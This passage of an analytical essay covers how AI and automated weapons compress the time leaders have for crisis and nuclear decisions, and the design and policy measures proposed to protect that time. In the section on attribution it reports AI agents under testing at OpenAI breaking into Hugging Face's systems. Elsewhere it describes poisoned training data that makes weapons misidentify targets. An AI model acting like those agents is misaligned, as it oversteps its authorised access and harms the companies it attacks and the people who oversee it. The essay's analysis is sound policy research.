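In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay challenge the idea that AI will make wars fast. They describe machine learning as a way to make predictions with little effort. A prediction is useful only if the data behind it are good and people have decided what they want and which mistakes they can accept. An enemy can hide or falsify the data, and allies and officials can disagree about the aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars fought with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and organizational trouble, and few quick victories.

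Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, compares war with the businesses in which AI has succeeded. An online store has data on millions of similar purchases made under stable laws, whereas wars are rare and enemies change their behavior on purpose. Lindsay also discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan in the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Engineers usually make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

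The war in Iran partly supports this view. The strike on Minab came from bad data and poor judgment, and thousands of strikes in the first weeks did not settle the conflict. According to Aydogan, President Trump was still threatening large new attacks in July 2026, more than four months into the war, while diplomats negotiated. But one war is little evidence, and political aims may explain its length better than software does.

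If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, leaders in a long war will have weeks or months to negotiate, but they could still have to make some decisions within minutes. A longer war also leaves more time for something to go wrong. If each month of fighting carried a 1 percent chance of a serious nuclear crisis, the chance of at least one would be about 3 percent in a three-month war and 21 percent in a two-year war.

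## Exchanges between automated systems without a human pause

In the crises described so far, a person had to give the order to fire. Some weapons and computer defenses can act without such an order. When both sides use them, the exchange may be over before any leader hears of it. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarizes the fear that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation, or even a "flash war." How much of a war could happen this way depends on how far the weapons must travel and whether anyone has authorized them in advance.

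### What can happen at machine speed

The times below are rough, and the activities overlap in practice.

| Activity | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or answering a cyberattack | Under a second to minutes | Software |
| Shooting down a missile close to a ship | Seconds | Software and the interceptor's flight |
| A clash between drones already within range | Seconds to minutes | Software and the weapons' flight |
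| A nuclear missile's flight | About 8 to 40 minutes | Distance |
| A political decision to use force | Minutes to weeks | People |
| Moving an army to a frontier | Days to months | Roads, railways and supplies |

Software largely sets the pace in the first three rows, and militaries sometimes have good reason to let it. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometers away, flying at about the speed of sound, the crew has roughly one minute to respond. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* notes that the Aegis system on American warships can detect and fire on incoming targets faster than people can. The article traces the danger to 1988, when an American ship with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. But the captain gave the order to fire, so having a person decide did not prevent the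 mistake. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, while members of his crew reported that it was descending toward them.

Automated systems fighting at machine speed can use up the weapons within range, but they can't bring in an army or occupy a city at that speed. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because distance hardly slows them.

The contrast in speed with July 1914 is narrower than it seems, because only forces that are already in contact and have permission to fire could go from peace to fighting in seconds. Russia took months to assemble the troops that invaded Ukraine in 2022, far longer than the whole July Crisis.

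The closest similarity to 1914 is that people write the rules in advance. Germany's war plan called for an attack on Liège by the third day of mobilization, and a drone's software could make it fire within a few seconds of a radio signal. Nobody could withdraw an order during a two-minute exchange, but in 1914 people had to carry out each step and could sometimes stop, as the Tsar did when he withdrew his first order for general mobilization.

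### An encounter between underwater vehicles

Uncrewed vessels are a likely starting point for such an exchange. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) expects them to become smaller, cheaper and harder to detect, which would make them more useful for hostile acts short of war. She argues that they fit poorly with maritime law and that the resulting friction may contribute to unpredictable escalation.

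Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes how an encounter between two countries' armed underwater vehicles might go wrong. The countries trained and tested their vehicles separately, and neither prepared them to meet another uncrewed system. State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside A's territorial waters. The table shows what happens next and adds how each government might see it.

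| Event | How A might see it | How B might see it |
|---|---|---|
| A's vehicles move closer and use active sonar | Identifying an unknown object | Hostile probing |
| B's vehicles jam the sonar | A hostile act | Protecting themselves |
| A's vehicles fire warning shots nearby | A signal to stop | An attack |
| B's vehicles fire missiles and sink A's | An unprovoked attack | Self-defense |

Nobody programmed either side to start a fight, and each rule might look reasonable on its own. American naval guidance, for example, does not count a warning shot as a use of force. A sailor might recognize one as a warning, but B's software treats any shot in its direction as an attack.

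A's leaders would probably learn of the exchange only after losing contact with their vehicles. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so the vehicles might not have reported the jamming or the shots. The records aboard A's vehicles would be on the seabed, but B's vehicles would still have theirs. If B shared its records to show that A had fired first, A's leaders would have to decide whether to believe them.

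Once the uncrewed vehicles had sunk, there might be nothing else nearby for either side's software to attack. The first use of force would have happened without a human decision, but people would still have to decide whether to send ships or aircraft. Leaders would start the crisis with losses, limited information and perhaps an angry public, but they could have hours or days to decide. The danger is much greater if the missiles hit a crewed ship, or if the governments have also put their larger forces under automatic rules.

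*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a set of recommendations to the Australian government, includes Deeks's advice on preventing such errors. Deeks proposes that close allies test how their systems interact when they treat each other as adversaries. Such a test might have exposed the chain of rules before anyone deployed the vehicles, although a real rival would not share its software for it. Deeks also warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

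That seems plausible, but a government might also find it easier to accept an apology that blamed a malfunction. Whether anyone died also matters. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then canceled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing a machine instead of a pilot seems to have made it easier for him to hold back.

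### RAND's wargame and a later one

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, used a wargame to study whether decisions made at machine speed would also make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea and a future China that dominated its region. The first three were trying to balance China's power, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

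Yuna Wong and her colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong, the study's lead author, described how the machines escalated in ways that the human players did not expect and could not manage. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the fighting in the game eventually killed people, and Wong said the game was different after that.

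To show resolve, the players also changed how much freedom they gave their systems. A government that did this in a real crisis would give up some control to make its rival take it more seriously. The rival might give its own systems more freedom in response, leaving both sides with less chance to stop a mistake. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to calm things down.

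A single exploratory game can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would. RAND's players were in a conventional conflict, so the game also doesn't show whether nuclear weapons would have made them more careful. The game is six years old, and the technology has changed a great deal since then.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution set a later game during a South China Sea crisis six years in the future, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In the scenario, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed large forces of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. The experts who played the game thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these systems even if China refused or broke its promises.

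Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. In Deeks's scenario, this could have prevented the clash, because B's vehicles would have had nothing to fire at if A's vehicles had kept their distance after B jammed their sonar. One side's caution can prevent a clash like this unless its rival's software fires without provocation.

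More recent games have also used AI players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used them in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, a scenario closer to the language-model simulations described earlier than to a clash between drones.

### How markets stop a crash

Financial markets offer real-world evidence of how automated systems react to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

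The Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 percent during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that this "Flash Crash" temporarily erased around $1 trillion in value. As in Deeks's encounter, each program was following its instructions, and no one had intended the result.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's own software stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price stabilized and began to recover, although many shares kept falling for several more minutes. The pause was far too short for people to confer, but it helped because it interrupted the selling and gave buyers a chance to return.

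American regulators later strengthened the rules for halting trading in single shares and in the whole market. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. China introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 percent in January 2016, and on the fourth trading day the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The government suspended the rule that evening. A pause can therefore speed up a crisis if people expect to lose by waiting, as German leaders did when Grey proposed talks in 1914.

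Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a mathematical model to explain why fast traders could make a market more fragile. Each investor must decide whether to "run," by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches the system's resilience. For example, a system with a resilience of 0.35 fails if at least 35 percent of them run. AI investors who run always get out, but slower human investors succeed only some of the time. Investors run if resilience is below this threshold:

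threshold = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis, μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a human who runs gets out in time. The table uses invented values, with c ÷ b at 0.5 and p at 0.6.

| AI share of investors | Threshold | Does a system with a resilience of 0.35 survive? |
|---|---|---|
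| 0% | 0.30 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.40 | No |
| 100% | 0.50 | No |

The system is equally strong in each row. It fails in the second and third because more investors can be sure of getting out, which makes running more attractive and puts those who stay in greater danger. Similarly, each of the two countries in the earlier waiting game had to worry about being the slower one.

Better information does not lower the threshold in this model. When investors have more accurate private information, fewer run from a healthy system, but nearly all run from a weak one. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to calm ordinary fluctuations while making rare crises faster and more severe. If crises between states worked the same way, leaders could become too confident in the software after seeing it settle many small disputes quickly, before a large one occurs. The researchers' prediction is theoretical,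 and they did not measure the effect in real markets.

They also doubt that trading halts would work as well against AI systems that could anticipate the rules and move their trades to other markets. They suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when prices fall far enough, so that investors have less reason to run.

An exchange can stop both buyers and sellers because all their orders pass through its computers, but no authority can switch off two rival countries' weapons. The rivals could agree on rules for pausing their systems, but each would have to trust the other to follow them. After the Flash Crash, exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because both sides accepted their record of every trade. Governments often disagree about who fired first, and deaths can't be reversed.

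### Finding out who acted

Finding out what happened in a clash between automated systems may take leaders much longer than the clash itself lasted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the technical report it published in August.

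After the attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it to agents that the company itself ran. Part of that week may have passed before anyone there knew what to look for, so the delay doesn't measure how long an investigation takes. But a government that had suffered such an attack would have less access to the evidence than OpenAI did. It would also have to decide whether the agents' owner had ordered the attack or lost control of them.

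Governments can take much longer to name an attacker in public. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military almost eight months later. They had probably reached that conclusion some time before.

A slow investigation can protect peace, because a leader who doesn't know whom to blame has a reason to wait. An automated defense that strikes back at once leaves no time to investigate. If an attack comes through hijacked hospital computers in a third country, for example, the defense may retaliate against the hospital.

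Deeks describes a more serious case, in which State B secretly corrupts the data used to train State A's underwater vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers from State C for a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at the ship and at a naval center in C. A would have to contact C immediately and perhaps let C's investigators examine the vehicles' software. C's leaders would have good reason to suspect that A had invented the sabotage, and A might need days to find proof of it. AI that helped investigators search the records faster could give C's leaders a reason to hold back before they committed to a response.

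### Why a government might remove the pause on purpose

A government might accept these risks because removing the pause could make its threats more believable. Suppose Russia invades a NATO member and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. NATO's leaders might doubt that a Russian president would carry out the threat, because NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They might doubt it less if a computer would launch Russia's weapons automatically.

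The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic launch system would similarly take the final choice away from a leader who might otherwise back down.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a partly automatic system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

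Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report an experiment on whether automation would make an aggressive threat more effective. They surveyed more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people would control the launch, and others read that a computer would attack automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

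Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. Members of Parliament were 9 points more likely to support backing down, but the sample was just over 100, so that difference comes from only a few politicians' answers and could be partly due to chance. On average, the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less certain of their estimates, and that this made some of them more cautious.

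The survey may overstate the effect, because respondents were told that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system existed, but it would be unlikely to share the code, in case the rival found a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a rival might back down even if it saw only a reasonable chance that the system was real. They add that public statements and intelligence reports could make the claim more credible.

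The threat could also backfire. Compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, the automated threat made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, favor more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. A state might win one confrontation this way but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

Schwartz and Horowitz concede that an automatic launch system could malfunction, that hackers could interfere with it, and that its operators might trust it too much. They expect most leaders to reject the idea, and they advise NATO never to adopt it. If such a system had been connected to the Soviet satellites that raised the false alarm of 1983, there would have been nobody in Petrov's position. Even a 0.1 percent chance of a false launch each day would add up to about a 3 percent chance over a 30-day crisis.

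The system would also change when leaders had time to decide. NATO's leaders could deliberate for as long as Estonia could hold out, but once the sensors detected an intervention, neither side would have any time left. A switch that let Russian leaders stop the launch would make the system safer, but if NATO knew about the switch, the threat would be less believable.

Countries that fear losing their leaders in a sudden attack, or that are losing a conventional war, would have the strongest reasons to take the risk. But Erskine and Miller find very little interest anywhere in fully automating the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision. The agreement did not cover the conventional weapons in Deeks's encounter, so a country could still let those fire on their own.

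## Design and policy choices that protect time for decision

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, can be met whether a president has two minutes or two days to decide on a launch. A government that wants to protect deliberation time therefore needs other measures too. It can change the software that advises its leaders, the way it bases its weapons and the rules it shares with rivals. Most of the evidence about software comes from laboratories and hospitals, because armed forces publish few tests of such software.

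### Recording a judgment before the machine answers

People often accept a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own view. A cognitive forcing function is an interface that interrupts this habit, commonly by making people record their own judgment before the software shows its answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this version and two others with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants chose first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation at once, though they still followed many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most,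 and a leader who dislikes such a feature can order the staff to turn it off.

Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent of the software, but not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

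A leader might cling to a recorded first idea in the same way. Kennedy, for example, would probably have written down an air strike on 16 October 1962. It may be safer to ask the warning officers for a judgment about a fact, such as how likely the attack is to be real, before they see the software's score. They have about three minutes on Blair's timeline, so a 15-second entry would take about 8 percent of their time. The president would then receive two separate opinions, because the score could not have influenced the officers' judgment. A country can do this whether or not its rival does.

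### Showing doubt and disagreement

The wording of a machine's answer affects how critically people read it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "it's not clear," had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A military would need to test expressions of doubt on its own officers, since a small change in wording may determine whether they notice the doubt.

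Confidence scores are hard to use well. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that the scores helped people judge when to trust an AI model, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. To correct the model, people also need some knowledge that it lacks. In missile warning, the score itself may be wrong, as it was in 1983. A confidence of 90 percent is meaningful if the software has been right in about nine of every ten similar cases, but there are no past nuclear missile attacks to check it against.

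Leaders also need to know when their advisers disagree. In August 1962, CIA director John McCone suspected that the Soviet Union was putting antiaircraft missiles in Cuba to protect nuclear ones. He repeated this suspicion in cables from his honeymoon in France, but the intelligence estimate of 19 September called such a deployment unlikely and did not record his view. An official who read only the estimate would have missed the strongest argument for sending more spy planes.

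Software can also raise an objection when nobody in the room does. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups a language model that argued against another AI system's recommendation. They found that the model could help the groups judge when to rely on the recommendation, usually without making the work feel much harder. The groups were doing an ordinary prediction task, so the result is weak evidence of how frightened officials would respond.

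Showing leaders doubt and dissent makes assessment take slightly longer, but helps them use their remaining time to question the advice. This could backfire when only two minutes remain, because a leader may just pick the assessment that fits what they already believed. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that an unresolved disagreement is a reason to wait, but a country that plans to launch before missiles land may not be able to follow that rule.

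### Keeping warnings separate and labeling the AI's part

Using one program to process data from separate satellites and radars can remove most of the protection that their separation gives against false alarms. Giving each channel its own software would prevent some false crises, but it would cost more, and officers would spend time on conflicting reports more often. The merged system that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would be more convenient, but it could make the channels depend on the same software unless its designers kept each channel's software separate.

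Separate programs can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that analyzed radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simple missile defense system. In a million test cases, versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Modern AI models may share even more errors, since their developers often train them on similar data.

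Shanahan proposes that American leaders require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Suppose three agencies tell a president that a rival is preparing to attack. If all three used the same language model to summarize the same intercepted messages, they may be repeating the same error, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Disclosure would let the president ask for an assessment made without the model.

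Attaching the label would take seconds, but officials would first have to trace what the AI contributed. Shanahan points out that AI output can enter a broader assessment without attribution, and that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. He wants the studies to begin now because there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

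### Letting software delay an action but never start one

A program that can only slow people down cannot start a war on its own. It could hold a warning report while prompting an officer to explain why the radar had detected nothing, but it could not raise an alert or send a launch order. On 3 June 1980, such a program might have flagged the order for bomber crews to start their engines, since no sensor data supported the numbers on the screen.

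A hospital trial shows both the benefit and the danger. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that blocked doctors from ordering two drugs that can cause bleeding when taken together. Doctors dropped the order 57 percent of the time when the software blocked it, compared with 14 percent when they saw only an ordinary warning. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

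In a missile crisis, a similar program might hold up a real warning. A rival could try to trigger it, for example by making one sensor appear faulty just before an attack. The delay would therefore have to be short, and an officer would have to be able to override it by giving a reason. If a president had seven minutes to deliberate, to take an illustrative case, a 30-second delay in assessment would use about 7 percent of that time. Stopping a false alarm would justify that small loss of time, provided the program seldom interrupted without cause. If it interrupted on every shift, officers would learn to override it without reading its question.

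Requiring another person's consent can serve the same purpose. SIPRI suggests requiring human authorization at several points before any use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. An extra decision-maker might catch an error the first one missed, but aides would need time to find and brief that person. A country that can wait for hours can accept this delay much more easily than one that must launch within minutes.

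### Pauses and boundaries for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need limits that work without a radio link. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers to make such weapons finish an attack within the time and area their commander intended. A weapon that cannot do that must stop or seek further instructions from its operator. The rule limits how far a mistake can spread, though a commander can still choose a large area and a long time.

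Distance can give people time to intervene. Suppose two underwater vehicles are 10 kilometers apart and heading toward each other at 10 knots each, or about 18.5 kilometers an hour:

10 km ÷ 37 km per hour ≈ 16 minutes

If each government ordered its vehicles to stop and report at that distance, officers would have about 16 minutes to send new orders, provided that the orders could reach the vehicles. Two drones flying toward each other at 200 kilometers an hour each would cover the same distance in 90 seconds. To give officers 16 minutes, they would need to report when they were more than 100 kilometers apart. That buffer would be hard to keep near Taiwan, where the strait is only about 130 kilometers across at its narrowest.

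Ending a pause needs as much care as starting one. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American commanders put Patriot missile launchers on standby after one battery shot down a British jet. On 2 April, another crew's screens showed an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once, killing an American pilot, Nathan White. A safer system would have required a second order before firing.

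A government can benefit from such limits even if its rival does not adopt them, as in the underwater clash that Deeks imagined. But a rival that knew the limits could use them to push the government's vehicles out of an area.

Shared rules would make that harder. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required crews to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks, and the two navies met regularly to review what had gone wrong. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles in 2021. Its rules would have to be simple enough for software to follow, so they would have to specify a distance rather than rely on a captain's interpretation of "keep clear".

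### Launching on warning or retaliating later

Better software might save a minute or two after a missile warning. A policy of retaliating only after warheads have landed removes the 30-minute deadline, because a president no longer has to act before impact. The president then has hours or days to decide, as long as enough weapons, leaders and communications survive.

A simple calculation shows what a leader gives up by waiting. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of launching at a false alarm. Launching on warning is worthwhile only if:

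p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

The table sets C at 100 and uses invented values for L.

| Country | Loss from waiting (L) | Confidence needed to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Most of its weapons are safe at sea | 5 | 95% |
| It would lose much of its ability to retaliate | 50 | 67% |
| It would lose nearly all of it | 100 | 50% |

Herbert Lin, who studies cybersecurity and nuclear policy at Stanford University, argues that AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on a country's posture, meaning how it deploys its weapons and plans to use them. Suppose leaders in three countries with different postures each think there is a 60 percent chance that an attack is real, and only the third country would launch. If good software found evidence of a sensor fault and lowered the figure to 30 percent, it would prevent a war there and change nothing in the other two. But if bad software raised the figure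 to 80 percent, the second country would launch as well. The first would wait in all three cases, so its survival would depend least on the quality of its software.

Supporters of launch on warning object that this calculation leaves out the option's role in deterring an attack. They argue that a rival has less reason to attack if it cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. If a president gave up the option, the rival might become more willing to strike in a crisis.

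The usual reply is that submarines would still make such an attack suicidal. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles and 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Suppose that an attack destroyed every silo, but eight submarines were at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads apiece. The country could still retaliate with 640 warheads:

8 × 20 × 4 = 640

The number is illustrative, but a far smaller one would be enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. The loss of the silos would therefore change the attacker's calculation only slightly. The reply is much weaker for a country with few submarines or none, and it would weaken for the United States too if AI made submarines easy to find.

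A stronger objection to waiting is that the first warheads might kill the president or cut the links to the submarines before anyone orders retaliation. A country that plans to wait therefore needs protected command posts, backup communications and clear rules on who takes over. Britain's prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders, who open them if the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements make waiting credible, but they put great responsibility on people who may know little about what has happened.

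A nuclear-armed state can also adopt a slower posture on its own, as Britain has. Since 1998, Britain has said that its patrolling submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. According to SIPRI, France has no policy or capability for launch on warning. A slower posture protects a country from its own false alarms even if a rival doesn't adopt one, but it doesn't prevent the rival's mistakes.

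In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, reasoning that a surprise disarming attack was extremely unlikely. He kept the capability, so a president could still have to decide whether to use it.

Some advocates would go further and make weapons physically slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. This would give leaders more time in a sudden alarm but could make a longer crisis more dangerous. If one country began putting warheads back on its missiles, its rival might hurry to do the same, much as governments hurried to mobilize in 1914. A policy of riding out an attack avoids that race because the weapons stay ready, but a rival cannot verify that the policy is real.

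### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a promise at the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make that decision. Britain and France made similar commitments later in 2022.

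The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence as well as the launch order. A human in the loop at those stages could check whether an alarm was real, although the text does not specify how much time that person should have.

The defense act that Congress passed in December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The statement is narrower than the 2022 policy because it includes no commitment to keep a human in the loop for the information that reaches the president. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

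On 16 November 2024, the White House reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, but he still counted it as a success that the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. The sentence covers the decision itself but not the information leaders would base it on, and it includes no means of checking compliance.

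The other main texts are also political commitments:

| Text | What it says | Support |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Humans should stay in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | 61 countries endorsed it at a summit in Seoul, but China did not |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | International law applies to military AI throughout its life, and states should keep discussing the risks | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions |
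| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, November 2025 committee vote | Nuclear-armed states should keep human control and oversight of these systems and of decisions to use nuclear weapons | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstentions |

REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

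Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 UN resolution. The United States and Russia both opposed the 2025 resolution, which the full General Assembly adopted that December by a similar margin. Given the United States' own policy, its vote does not necessarily mean that it wants machines to launch its weapons. But the resolution has little force without the support of the countries that own most of the warheads.

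According to Shanahan, the first draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI asked states to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, but governments removed that language, and the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the progress since their 2024 article modest.

### Why human control of launch does not protect time

Human control ensures that a person gives the final order, but how long that person has to decide depends on missiles, radars, software and war plans. Suppose AI speeds up a conventional war so much that a president has ten minutes to consider nuclear use instead of ten hours. The government would still be keeping its promise of human control, but the president would have 98 percent less time to decide.

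Officials can sincerely favor both human control and faster decisions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would help his command "enable and accelerate decision-making" and would remain subordinate to human authority. A promise of human control leaves open whether leaders will use the time saved to think or to act sooner.

SIPRI argues that decision-support systems affect nuclear risk more by weakening the conditions people need to exercise judgment than by removing people. A commander who depends on a machine's summary and has no time to question it is still formally in control, but is poorly placed to exercise judgment. Automated self-defense and decision support, which Erskine and Miller distinguish, therefore need different safeguards. A rule against automatic launch helps with automated self-defense, while decision support requires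 time, independent information and a staff willing to disagree.

Human control is still worth having, since without it leaders would have no decision to deliberate over. A stronger promise would also protect their time to decide. For example, two governments might each pledge not to use nuclear weapons in response to a warning alone. Neither could fully verify the other's pledge, but each could change its training and war plans so that officers no longer rehearsed launching before the first enemy warhead exploded.

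### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a communication channel for AI incidents, and they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the channel in almost the same words, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence." Trump did not propose tight limits, and wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

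The channel could help a government work out sooner whether an attack was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking on purpose.

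A government cannot explain an incident before it knows about it. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the United States and China would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

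A message also needs supporting evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Sharing computer records would help, but the records might reveal how a company's models work or how a country defends its networks. An early message could at least say that an investigation had begun and name someone to contact.

A crisis channel between governments is useless if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined the American defense secretary's request to speak with his Chinese counterpart. Technical staff who talk every month may be more likely to answer than ministers in the middle of a public dispute.

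*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary published by Wallstreetcn before the November talks, suggested a fuller set of rules. It said the two sides needed to define what counts as a major risk and agree on which incidents they must report, how soon, what information they would share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. A reporting deadline would do the most to protect time for deliberation, because a leader could know how long to wait before treating silence as suspicious.

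Officials announced more in November but gave few details. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." This would go beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional war.

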